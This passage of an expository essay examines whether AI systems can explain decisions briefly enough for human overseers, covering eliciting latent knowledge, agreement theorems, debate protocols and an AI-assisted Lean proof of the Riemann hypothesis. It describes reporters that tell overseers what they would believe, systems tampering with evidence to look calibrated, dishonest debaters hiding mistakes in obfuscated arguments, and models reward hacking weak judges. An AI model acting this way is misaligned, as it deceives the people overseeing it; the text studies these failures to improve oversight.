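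One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond in the model's own terms and converts its position into a human category. Another, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The two give identical answers throughout training, because the people who wrote the training answers understood every case. When a plan is good enough to fool a person, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". Any mistakes in the training answers give the human simulator a better score, because it reproduces them. Christiano and colleagues consider richer training data and several ways of favouring honest reporters, and argue that none of them solves the problem in the worst case.

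The overseer, then, cannot tell from a short answer alone whether it is honest. A long answer from a human simulator would be no better, because it would consist of whatever steps a person would find convincing. The overseer needs a reason to trust the reporter, and a good enough reason might serve for every later question. In that case, the overseer does a large amount of work once, and each later decision needs only a short answer. But if every new generation of systems needs a new and harder demonstration of honesty, the work of establishing trust will keep growing even if the answers stay short.

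Extra sensors could have the same problem. Christiano and colleagues agree that installing many independent cameras is sensible, but they do not want to rely on them. People might have to keep adding more to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

### Why the facts that matter might be few

One bit is enough for the vault because the owner cares about one thing. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, a few facts might be enough much more generally. Its proponent, the alignment researcher John Wentworth, writes in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that the information about a system that matters "far away" from it is usually much smaller than a full description of the system. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, but someone who wants to know how hard it pushes on a piston needs only its pressure. A village 30 kilometres below the dam is affected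 by how much water arrives and when, but hardly at all by the eddies around the gates. Wentworth adds in a set of slides that something like this must be true fairly often for science to work as well as it does.

The second part of the hypothesis is that many different kinds of mind will settle on roughly the same summaries. An overseer needs both parts, because the first makes a short message possible and the second makes it likely that the overseer will understand it. If only the first were true, the system might compress its forecast into five numbers that meant nothing to the operator.

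One commenter in the discussion under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* doubts the second part because people with similar brains already form different concepts. Traditional Polynesian navigators track a voyage by picturing a third island and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought it was an emergency refuge, although the island was sometimes entirely imaginary. The navigators had just as much trouble with Western maps. Both methods work, so navigating the same sea does not require a single set of concepts. Still, outsiders did eventually work out what the third island was for, so the difference in concepts made the explanation longer but not impossible.

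In the same discussion, Wentworth accepts that needs affect which concepts people use. Islanders near the equator, for example, may never form the concept of snow. But Wentworth claims that the available concepts are well separated, so two people who have a concept of snow will mean the same thing by it. That would explain how people learn what a word means from a handful of examples. This separation helps an overseer who already has the concept, but one who lacks it still has to be taught it.

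A summary can also be small compared with the system and still be too large for a person to hold in mind. Wentworth's example is the DNA sequence that trees of one kind share. People can still refer to the sequence and learn things about it, and a reference like this may be enough for a decision. An operator can act on "this is the pattern that preceded the last four floods" without seeing the whole pattern. When a decision depends on the details, someone has to shorten the summary further, and another commenter points out that what to leave out depends on what the listener values.

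### What people could ever understand

The physicist David Deutsch makes the broader claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that can be explained. Like the argument from the extended Church-Turing thesis, his argument treats minds as computers, any of which can run another's programs with enough time and memory. If another mind understands more because it is faster or remembers more, people can make up the difference with notes and machines. Deutsch regards the idea of an explanation that people could not understand even with these aids as an appeal to the supernatural.

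The philosopher Colin McGinn defends the opposite view in "Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?" (1989). He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if the mind's ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that theory. Rats cannot grasp some things that monkeys can, and monkeys cannot grasp some things that people can. It would be surprising if people were the first animals with no such limits. McGinn thinks that people are cognitively closed to whatever explains how the brain produces consciousness.

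Even if Deutsch is right about what people can understand, his claim puts no limit on how long understanding takes. An operator who spent an hour on each of the 488,280 unshared ideas in the earlier example would need 244 years of full-time work, even though the operator could understand every one of them. Deutsch's claim rules out an infinitely long explanation, but it allows the length to grow at any rate.

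McGinn's view also leaves open whether explanations must grow without limit. Anaesthetists need to know that a drug will prevent pain during an operation, and they can know this without knowing how the brain produces pain. A permanent gap in understanding lengthens the explanation needed for a decision only when the decision depends on what people cannot understand.

### How long two honest reasoners need to talk

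A result in theoretical computer science comes closer to proving that explanations can stay short. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann considered two people, here Alice and Bob, who start with the same prior, meaning they assign the same probability to every possible state of the world. They then see different evidence and update their beliefs perfectly. Aumann proved that if each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on, the two estimates must be equal.

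Aumann's theorem does not limit how long Alice and Bob have to talk before they reach that point. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proved a limit in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), having originally conjectured that the conversation might be absurdly long. In the simplest version, Alice and Bob want to estimate a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a flood. They take turns stating their estimates, and each updates after hearing the other's. They count as agreeing once the probability that their estimates differ by more than ε is no greater than δ. This takes at most 1/(δε²) messages. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the limit is 1/(0.1 × 0.01) = 1,000 messages. The limit does not depend on how much Alice and Bob know.

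The proof measures how well informed a person is by the average square of their estimates. For a fair coin toss, this average is 0.25 for someone who has not seen the result and always gives heads a probability of 0.5, and it rises to 0.5 for someone who has seen the result and says 0 or 1. When Alice speaks, Bob can combine her estimate with his own evidence, and so becomes better informed than she was. If they still disagree by more than 0.1 in at least a tenth of cases, the measure rises by more than 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001. Estimates cannot exceed 1, so the measure cannot either, and it can rise by this much at most 1,000 times.

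The figure of 1,000 shows how the length scales and is not a forecast. Exact estimates may need many digits, so Aaronson also analysed a version in which each message is just "high", "medium" or "low". The number of messages is still of order 1/(δε²), but the constant in the proof, which Aaronson did not try to reduce, is 3,072, so the guaranteed limit is about three million messages. Real exchanges could be much shorter. In one of Aaronson's examples, stating estimates in turn takes almost 1/ε² messages, while a better procedure takes two short ones.

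In this model, a very wide gap in knowledge shortens the conversation. If the system knows everything the operator knows and more, the operator should adopt the system's first estimate, and they agree after a single message. The model gets this result by assuming that the operator trusts the system, and that trust was missing in the example of the three bits about the gates.

### What the theorem takes for granted

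Alice and Bob must be honest, and each must know what evidence the other would have in every possible state of the world. That knowledge lets Bob learn a lot from a number alone. In Aaronson's illustration, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice says 90 per cent. If the assumptions hold, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90 per cent on average. Human listeners seldom change their estimates that much, because they do not know what evidence the other person's number is based on. An operator who hears "0.9" from a system with unfamiliar concepts does not know this either, and would need an explanation to find out.

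Agreement is also a weaker goal than finding the right answer. Suppose that whether the valley floods depends in a completely irregular way on Alice's and Bob's records taken together. Each sees only their own records and estimates the probability of a flood at 0.5. They agree immediately, although their combined records would show whether the valley floods. Aaronson notes that they would have to exchange about as many bits as their records contain to approximate an arbitrary function of this kind.

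The tolerance δ is the probability of failure that the theorem allows, measured by the shared prior. Alice and Bob therefore expect at the start to agree, but the theorem gives no guarantee if their prior is badly wrong about the world. Aaronson conjectures that guaranteeing agreement in every possible state would sometimes take a number of bits proportional to everything the parties know. If so, conversations could be short in nearly all cases and extremely long in a few.

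Perfect updating is another unrealistic requirement. Aaronson describes a way for reasoners with limited computing power to imitate it. The work does not depend on how much they know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion when both tolerances are 0.1, and Aaronson calls the procedure impractical. He also rejects the common prior as a useful idealisation for understanding disagreement. Five-year-olds listening to a Sunday school teacher are acquiring a prior, not updating a shared one over all possible religions. An AI system and a person, with different histories and different machinery, have even less reason to share a prior.

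### Agreement without perfect reasoning

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace the assumption of perfect reasoning with a condition that people and machines could plausibly meet. Their example is a doctor working with a prediction model. The model has learned from far more patients, but the doctor notices things that are hard to enter as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. Each day the two exchange predictions about a new case until the predictions are close enough, and then the outcome becomes known.

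The condition is a slightly stronger form of calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days with a 70 per cent forecast. Collina and colleagues also require each party's predictions to be right on average for each value of the other's most recent prediction. If the model predicts 70 per cent after the doctor has predicted 40, the outcome should occur in 70 per cent of such cases. They give an efficient method for turning any prediction model into a conversation partner that approximately meets this condition. If the doctor meets it too, the two agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds, matching Aaronson's limit, on all but a fraction δ of days. On the days they agree, their final predictions are also more accurate than their first ones.

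The result most relevant to explanation length is about conversations in which each party names only the action it thinks best for the doctor's goals. The parties stop when each thinks the other's choice is within ε of the best, on a scale where the worst outcome scores 0 and the best scores 1. This takes at most 1/(εδ) rounds, regardless of the number of possible outcomes. In contrast, exchanging full predictions about d different outcomes could take d times as long as exchanging predictions about one.

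| Tolerances | Limit when the parties exchange estimates, 1/(ε²δ) | Limit when they exchange preferred actions, 1/(εδ) |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.25, δ = 0.25 | 64 | 16 |
| ε = 0.1, δ = 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| ε = 0.01, δ = 0.1 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| ε = 0.01, δ = 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

With eight gate settings and both tolerances at 0.1, the operator and the system would exchange at most 100 messages of three bits each, or 300 bits in total. This limit extends the argument about bits per choice from a single order to a two-way conversation that improves the decision.

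The drawback is that trust has to come from experience. Calibration is an average over many days, and the number of days the method needs grows with the number of possible outcomes. A reservoir might see one extreme storm in a century, so neither party can build a record for it, and the storm could fall within the 10 per cent of days for which the theorem gives no guarantee. Both parties must also see what really happened at the end of each day. In the SmartVault, the owner sees a picture of a diamond whether or not the diamond is there, and a system that could tamper with the evidence in this way could appear perfectly calibrated.

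### Different starting points

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) drops the assumption of a common prior and asks how much people and AI systems must communicate to agree about several objectives at once. With N agents, M objectives and D distinguishable states of the world, perfectly rational agents can always reach approximate agreement within on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. For one person, one AI system and one objective, this reduces to order D + 1/(ε²δ²), as Nayebi (2025) set out in an earlier version.

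When both tolerances are 0.1, the second term is 10,000. The first term, which comes from building a shared prior, can be far larger. With only thirty yes-or-no facts about the world, D is already about a billion. Aaronson's limit did not depend on how much the parties knew, but the guarantee without a common prior does.

Nayebi also proves lower limits on how much communication agreement requires in the worst case. For some objectives and priors, every procedure needs at least order MN² log(1/ε) bits, where M is the number of objectives and N is the number of parties. With one objective, two parties and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 13 bits, up to an unspecified constant factor. That doesn't rule out short explanations of single decisions. The limit becomes a serious obstacle when M is huge, and Nayebi mainly argues against the hope of giving an AI system a complete account of human values.

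A stronger lower limit, of order MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)), does include the number of states; ν measures how far apart the two priors are. This limit applies to procedures in which the parties first build a common prior by a particular method and each bit can shift the odds only by a limited factor. Nayebi argues that rational agents normally update in such small steps. Teaching may fit this description less well, since a single remark can show someone that a whole line of thought was mistaken.

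Nayebi's results are less favorable for agents with limited computing power that learn about the world by sampling it. If two priors differ mainly over one very rare event, the agents may need a number of samples exponential in D to encounter it. Nayebi concludes that limited agents in large worlds will always leave some rare and harmful states poorly covered, and that oversight should focus on situations where safety is at stake.

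None of these formulas includes the capability gap. The gap could enter through D, if a better system distinguishes states that its overseer treats as the same. The system may see a hundred differences between two moderate storms, while the operator may only need to know whether each will flood the valley. In that case, D is 2 for that decision and stays at 2 as the system improves. In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, a plain-language summary of the work, Nayebi advises developers to compress the set of states. When a commenter suggested that Wentworth's theory of abstraction might show where this is possible, Nayebi agreed that the two fit together well. The formal case for short explanations therefore depends partly on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is still a conjecture.

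### Who decides which facts matter

The designers of the SmartVault decided in advance that the diamond was what mattered. Most overseers do not have such a clear question. Naming one fact on a long list takes few bits, but someone has to know which fact to pick. If the operator writes the questions, they will cover only the dangers the operator has thought of. If the system selects the facts, it may leave out the one that would have changed the operator's mind, and the operator will see no sign that anything is missing.

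A sensible compromise is to keep a standing list of questions and require the system to add any other fact that it predicts would change the decision. This would keep explanations short as long as the system is honest and predicts the operator's reactions well. Establishing that the system has left nothing out is harder. Suppose that an early release would sink barges moored below the dam, but only if the tide is high. The system can report this in one sentence. But 30 such conditions form 435 pairs and more than a billion possible combinations, and a claim that no others matter has to cover all of them. The grounds for believing that the list is complete may therefore be very long even when the relevant facts are brief. Overseers might be able to check the claim without following all of these grounds, for example through certificates or debate.

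Another difficulty is that some side effects may have no short name. Over many years, a system that fine-tunes every release of water might change the river's temperature, silt and seasonal timing in a combination that ruins it for the fish and the farms. No gauge measures that combination and no word describes it, so nobody would include it in their list of questions.

One response is to measure side effects in general without naming them. Nayebi's proposal for a controllable agent ranks five objectives in strict order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping its off-switch working, telling the truth, keeping its impact low, and pursuing its task. The test for low impact compares each action with doing nothing and checks whether the agent could reverse it. An agent could then simply report "this cannot be undone", whatever the harm was. However, the test covers only one step ahead, so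 it could miss damage that builds up over thousands of small releases of water from a dam. It might also be too strict for a dam, because the agent cannot put released water back.

The operator could instead ask a broad question, such as whether the people of the valley would object if they knew everything the system knows. The answer is still one bit, and it covers harms that have no name, but it depends on a judgement about what people value. Christiano and colleagues chose to ask about the diamond partly because its location is an objective fact about the outside world. Even for that question, they could not guarantee an honest answer.

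How much these objections matter may vary with the subject. The AI risk researcher David Manheim has suggested that superhuman work could remain intelligible in some domains and not in others. Even the strongest chess programs still play by the rules of chess, and people can follow most of their moves. A city has to suit its residents, so a design that nobody could find their way around would be a bad one. Manheim is less confident about treatments for ageing, where someone would have to foresee harms that appear decades later without waiting decades for a trial. Short explanations are most plausibly sufficient where results come quickly and people already have words for what could go wrong. Unlike a thirty-year plan for the river, tonight's gate setting is such a case, at least for flooding, because everyone in the valley will know within days whether the water reached the houses.

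## The view that overseers can check what they cannot follow

The argument for a thirty-year flood-control plan may be too long for anyone to read, and short-term results can't show whether the plan is good. Some researchers accept that arguments like this will keep growing but think overseers can still make well-founded decisions about them. The overseer would judge only a small part of the argument, chosen by a second AI system that is rewarded for exposing mistakes. If this works, explanation length can stay bounded even as the full argument grows.

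### One judgement, however long the argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, analyse a debate between two AI systems, a proposer and a critic. In its simplest form the debate has three stages:

1. The proposer writes out its whole argument. Wherever a step depends on human judgement, it predicts what a person would say.
2. The critic points to one step that it says is wrong.
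3. The judge reads that step and consults a person at most once. The critic wins if the step is wrong, and the proposer wins if it is right.

One example is a long legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars. Suppose that checking the contract takes a million steps. An honest critic can point to a wrong step if there is one, while a dishonest critic loses whichever step it picks if they are all right. The critic does all the searching, so a person judges only one step, and would still judge only one if the check took a billion. An honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the argument itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

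People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version for uncertain judgements. In their example, an AI system reviews research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and excludes a study because of a flaw in its method. The proposer states the probability that a person would see the flaw, say 3/4. If the critic objects, the judge asks a number of people and rules for the proposer if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

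The number of people needed grows with the square of K, a measure of how strongly a small shift in people's answers can shift the conclusion. It depends on the argument's length only indirectly, because K can be as large as the number of steps when the argument is delicate. Even a fixed number of judgements can be large. When K is 1, the constants in the published protocol call for about 20 million answers, though those constants serve a proof and are no guide to practice.

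The guarantee also has conditions. A person must be able, given enough time, to check the argument by judging each step in turn. The proposer must be able to write out the whole argument, which is infeasible if an n-step argument takes n^100 human steps. Both debaters must predict human judgements accurately, and those judgements must be right, because the critic gains nothing by pointing to a faulty step that people would approve. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a protocol can tolerate a judge who is wrong about some questions.

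In this design, people judge debates only during training. Afterwards, the two systems debate each answer without a human judge, and users trust the proposer's answer unless the critic objects. A reservoir operator might therefore never see a disputed step. The operator would open the gates on the grounds that the critic had not objected and that training had made it good at finding mistakes.

### Three thousand steps instead of a billion

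Recursive debate is meant for arguments too long to write out in full. The proposer argues in large steps that only another AI system can assess, and expands a step only if the critic disputes it.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 large steps, each made up of 1,000 smaller steps, each of which is made up of 1,000 steps that a person can judge. The full argument has a billion of these smallest steps, and reading them at one minute each would take more than 8,000 years of full-time work. In a recursive debate, the proposer writes the 1,000 large steps and the critic disputes one. The proposer expands that step into 1,000 smaller ones, and the critic again disputes one. After one more round, the proposer has written 3,000 steps, and a person judges only the last one disputed.

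*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates this with a large change to a computer program. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the proposer traces the function's steps to defend it. The critic then disputes a call to a software library. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the version in use differs from the documented one. A person can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the program.

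A fourth level would make the full argument 1,000 times as long and add 1,000 steps to the debaters' work, without adding to the person's. But this works only if the critic knows which step to dispute at every level. When an argument is written out in steps a person can judge, the critic can find the mistake because it can predict how a person would judge each step. But a large step may be a claim that neither AI system can settle.

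### Arguments with a mistake that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano introduced the term "obfuscated argument" for a long argument that both debaters know contains a mistake, although neither can find it. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, the 617-digit product of two large secret primes. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors, but nobody knows a fast way to factor a number like this.

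Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 has any smaller prime factors. The honest debater runs a fast test, which shows that it does, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But if the honest debater could reliably tell which one, it could factor RSA-2048 by repeatedly narrowing the range.

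The dishonest debater can keep splitting each range of possible factors into smaller ones. A judge who checks one small range will almost certainly find no factor in it, so the false argument passes the check. The dishonest debater can also claim that an honest proof contains a mistake that is too hard to find. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, an opponent who insists it contains a mistake, and a sample step that looks fine.

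Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to fool a judge, because the proof that the test works is obviously much easier to check than the factors are to find. They are more worried about a general recipe that can make a false argument look ordinary. Suppose the dishonest debater wants to defend the false claim that holding the water tonight is safe. It chooses a statement that has an even chance of being true and that nobody can settle, such as "the storm will stall over the eastern slope". It then makes two claims:

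- The storm will stall over the eastern slope.
- If the storm stalls over the eastern slope, holding the water is safe.

Exactly one of these two claims is false. If the storm does stall there, the "if" claim is false, because holding the water is not safe. If the storm stalls elsewhere, the claim about the storm is false, and the "if" claim is logically true because its condition is not met. The honest debater knows that one of the two is wrong but can only guess which. The dishonest debater can split each claim the same way, using new uncertain statements. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

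This removes the advantage of recursion. If each level has 1,000 steps and the critic has to guess which one is wrong, its chance of reaching the mistake through three levels is one in a billion. It would need about a billion debates on average to find the mistake, which is as much work as checking the full argument.

### What the human debaters found

Barnes and Christiano came to this problem through experiments in which people who knew physics debated physics questions before crowd workers who knew less. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. The second condition made sure the debate questions were hard for the judges.

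The debaters tried to win with both true and false answers, and the researchers changed the rules whenever a dishonest tactic worked. In a debate about icebergs floating in water, one debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one part of the argument and the ice plus an air bubble in another. The researchers responded by adding cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it first used the phrase. The copy does not know which meaning will be convenient later. People cannot be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead. Another rule made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose which claim to examine next, so that a dishonest debater could not keep steering towards irrelevant points.

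None of the rules stopped obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could construct one for every physics question they had been studying, including the icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Honest arguments were often no easier to judge. Some had about 30 statements before the debaters had written out half of the argument, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a statement to rule for the honest side. They thought this was probably too much to expect of a judge.

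They did not measure how often obfuscation would succeed. In a later interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes said that they had written and looked over a number of these arguments but had not robustly shown by experiment that the tactic works. Barnes was still pessimistic, and thought the problem made debate much less powerful than they had hoped.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument if it is small enough for a random search to find a mistake, or if it would take many mistakes to overturn it. They believed that many important decisions have no argument of either kind. An expert may be right to be 90 per cent confident because of concepts learned from thousands of cases, but unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check. The expert's short argument depends on those concepts, and if it were written without them, it might be too long for even the expert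 to search for mistakes.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the mistake

One possible defence is to test whether a debater can answer the kind of question its argument depends on. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* applies this to factoring. The critic multiplies two primes of its own choosing and asks a fresh copy of the proposer whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy confidently says no, the critic can produce the factor. But for some problems built on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is hard to reverse, the critic would struggle to create even one question with a known answer. A reader also pointed out that the copy could reply "I don't know".

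*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, introduces a form of debate in which no one has to find the mistake. A prover splits its claim into parts, and an estimator estimates how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this for the chosen part until they reach a claim that a person can judge. The prover gains points when it correctly identifies an error in the estimates, and the estimator loses the same number.

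Suppose a false argument has ten parts, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each part a 90 per cent chance of being true. It can still give the whole argument no chance of being true, because one false part is enough to make it fail. The prover will probably choose a true part, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the mistake among ten parts again at the next level, the estimate is off by at most 1 point. A prover that cannot find its own mistake therefore gains very little from hiding it.

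More generally, by the theorem, every prover has an estimator whose probabilities the prover cannot tell from the truth on average. The theorem limits how much larger than the prover this estimator must be, but the limit includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts at each level. This factor is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten, so each level can have only a few parts. The proof also constructs the estimator by a procedure that requires the true answers, so nobody can run it. Developers would have to rely on training to produce an estimator that does as well.

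### Why a sound argument can fail

The method that rejects arguments with a hidden mistake can also reject an honest prover's argument. Suppose all ten parts of an argument are true and all ten are necessary. A dishonest estimator can again give each part a 90 per cent chance and insist that exactly one is false. Each estimate is off by only 10 points, but the estimator wrongly concludes that the whole argument fails. The protocol cannot distinguish this case from the obfuscated one, so it rejects both.

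An honest prover therefore needs a stable argument, in which small errors about the parts cause only small errors about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, when the probability of each part is off by at most ε, the probability of the conclusion is off by at most ρ × ε. If an argument has ten parts and all are necessary, ρ is 10. The original 2025 version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. A July 2026 revision corrects the definition and the theorem.

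Evidence that accumulates can be much more stable. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the question is whether a majority do. To reverse the majority, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong. Even with the doubt spread evenly to keep it as small as possible for each study, every favourable study would need a 25 per cent chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

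*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a simpler protocol. The proposer splits a claim into parts, and the critic can object that the argument is too sensitive to them. If the objection is correct, the proposer loses. Otherwise the critic picks a part at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that part.

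Suppose the proposer falsely says that two-thirds of the published papers support a claim, when the majority do not. It must then have misreported at least a quarter of the papers it counts as support, so checking one of its supporting papers at random finds a false statement at least a quarter of the time. If the proposer says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one misreported paper could change the result, and a random check might find it only one time in 50. The protocol does not accept arguments that so few errors could overturn. Its guarantee holds for each question, whereas the guarantee of prover-estimator debate holds only on average.

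Over d levels, the critic catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. The table compares three kinds of argument, each with three levels and 99 parts per claim.

| How each claim depends on its 99 parts | ρ | Order of checks needed (ρ³) | Statements at the bottom level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority is needed and two-thirds are true | about 4 | about 64 | 970,299 |
| A majority is needed and 50 are true | 50 | 125,000 | 970,299 |
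| All 99 must be true | 99 | 970,299 | 970,299 |

In the first case, running the debate 191 times would catch a false claim with 95 per cent probability. In the last case, debate has no advantage over checking everything.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses only people's verdicts and not how they reach them. The number of checks therefore grows exponentially with the number of levels. When ρ is 4, three levels require 64 checks and ten require about a million. If more capable systems use arguments with more levels, even stable arguments will need more checking.

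Whether this means that explanations for the overseer keep growing depends on who does the checking. The limit applies to the critic and the judge together. A critic that can predict people's verdicts could make a million checks itself and show a person only the one that failed. If its predictions are unreliable, people have to do more of the checking. The claim that the human share stays constant therefore depends on how well AI systems can predict human judgement.

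A protocol with a single AI system still needs robust arguments. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops such protocols for computations that consult a black box. According to Li and colleagues, these protocols work when the result stays the same even if a small fraction of the black box's answers are wrong, or when the answers have a particular algebraic structure. There is no known reason to expect human judgements to have that structure.

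Some researchers who admire the theory think the practical problem remains. Barnes and Christiano had asked how a judge could accept a long, delicate argument that is true while rejecting one that is false. Prover-estimator debate protects the judge by rejecting both. Arguments that a plan is safe are often delicate, because one failed gate or overlooked house can make the whole plan unsafe. Additional evidence can make the case more robust, as extra tests do for a computer program. But the errors in that evidence must be independent, so ten flood forecasts that rely on the same faulty gauge are little better than one.

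### Experiments with trained debaters

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play the prover and the estimator in debates over multiple-choice questions about long passages of text. A stronger AI system judged the final claims. The estimator's probabilities did not improve steadily. Its accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and in a sample debate it gave estimates near 50 per cent at every level. The prover hardly changed its behaviour during training and often split claims into parts that had little to do with the original claims.

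Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training rewards, and say that scale alone does not explain it. Their experiment cannot establish this, because the largest model had only 8 billion parameters and trained for 120 rounds. The small models did not learn the game, and the experiment included no arguments with deliberately hidden mistakes, so it does not test whether competent players could defeat obfuscation.

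A simpler form of debate has produced better results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports work at Google DeepMind in which a weaker AI judge supervised the training of a stronger model on mathematics problems. When the model trained alone, the judge's scores kept rising, but the share of correct answers soon peaked and then fell, because the model had learned to get high scores without being correct. According to the researchers' summary of the same title, training with an opposing debater reduced this problem.

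The researchers could measure accuracy because the mathematics problems had known answers. They warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning when a problem has no known answer. They also scored only final answers, so a model could succeed with faulty reasoning, which oversight by debate is supposed to catch.

The results also depend on the judge and on what debate is compared with. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer, on problems in code, logic and mathematics. Debate did better if the weaker judge was capable enough. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that consultancy can look artificially weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it would not endorse. It adds that a safety argument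 based on debate needs further assumptions, including one about obfuscated arguments.

Most of these experiments use an AI model as the judge, but people may respond differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested both kinds of judge on 100 points about ten little-known scientific and technological topics. Some judges began with a true general view and others with a false one. Debate led the people, but not the weaker models, to correct their judgements. Experiments with AI judges may therefore underestimate how much debate would help a human overseer. However, explaining a little-known topic is much easier than justifying a conclusion that no person could reach.

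### Certifying a claim and understanding it

An overseer who understands an argument can reuse its ideas, notice when they no longer apply, and see when someone has asked the wrong question, while one who has only certified a claim knows just that it passed a check. Debate gives the judge even less insight than certifying a claim. Barnes told Filan that a transcript need not convince the judge by itself, because it supports the answer only if the debaters would have challenged any mistake elsewhere. The judge's confidence therefore depends on how the debaters were trained as well as on the step the judge sees.

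The strongest certificates require a precise question. Classic results in complexity theory show that a weak checker can verify the work of a much more powerful system, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that those methods apply only to tasks with exact mathematical definitions. They could be used to check whether a schedule keeps the lake below 100 metres in each of 500 simulated storms, but not whether the schedule is good for the valley. Debate can address the second question by consulting people, but their mistakes then carry over into the result.

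*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters prove mathematical claims in Lean and use debate for claims that rest on less exact evidence. This would suit mathematical proofs well, because a single false step can ruin a proof, and debate handles that kind of fragility badly, whereas a computer can check every step.

Someone still has to confirm that the statement the computer checked is the one people meant. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, was proved with AI in November 2026. A reader of the Lean proof can leave the steps to the computer but still has to check the wording of the theorem. In a smaller example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues used Lean to check their main theorem about uncertain judgements, but the Lean version uses a different source of randomness and different constants from the printed protocol. They tell readers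 who are unsure to trust the constants in the Lean version. A reader has to compare the two statements to find these differences, because the proof checker only checks the Lean version.

Comparing statements is easy when they use familiar ideas but harder when a system uses its own concepts, such as the stalling index. A computer could certify that the index stays below three, but the operator would still need an explanation of what that means. Such explanations could grow as systems adopt less familiar concepts.

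A statement in plain words can still leave out something important. A schedule that opens every gate at the first sign of rain would keep the lake below the top of the dam in all 500 storms, but it could flood the village each time. The certificate would still be correct, because the statement does not mention the village. Checking the proof would not reveal this omission, which the operator could notice only by knowing the valley.

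## Whether long AI-written proofs can be shortened

A certificate doesn't show whether a claim has a short explanation. An explanation may be long because the claim requires it, in which case better writing can shorten it only so much, and harder claims will need longer explanations. It may also be long only because it follows the first argument someone found, and a later argument may be far shorter. Mathematics is a good place to study this because a computer can confirm that a long proof and a short one establish exactly the same statement.

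### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how the prime numbers are spread out. Mathematicians can predict how common primes should be on average, and the hypothesis implies that the real distribution never strays too far from that prediction (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). More exactly, the hypothesis is that the zeta function, a formula that encodes the primes, equals zero only on a single vertical line, apart from one well-understood family of points.

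On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. Alpöge published only Lean code, with no paper explaining the argument. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counted 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a report for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, wrote that this was seven times the size of Mathlib, the standard Lean library, and that only one file contained any comments.

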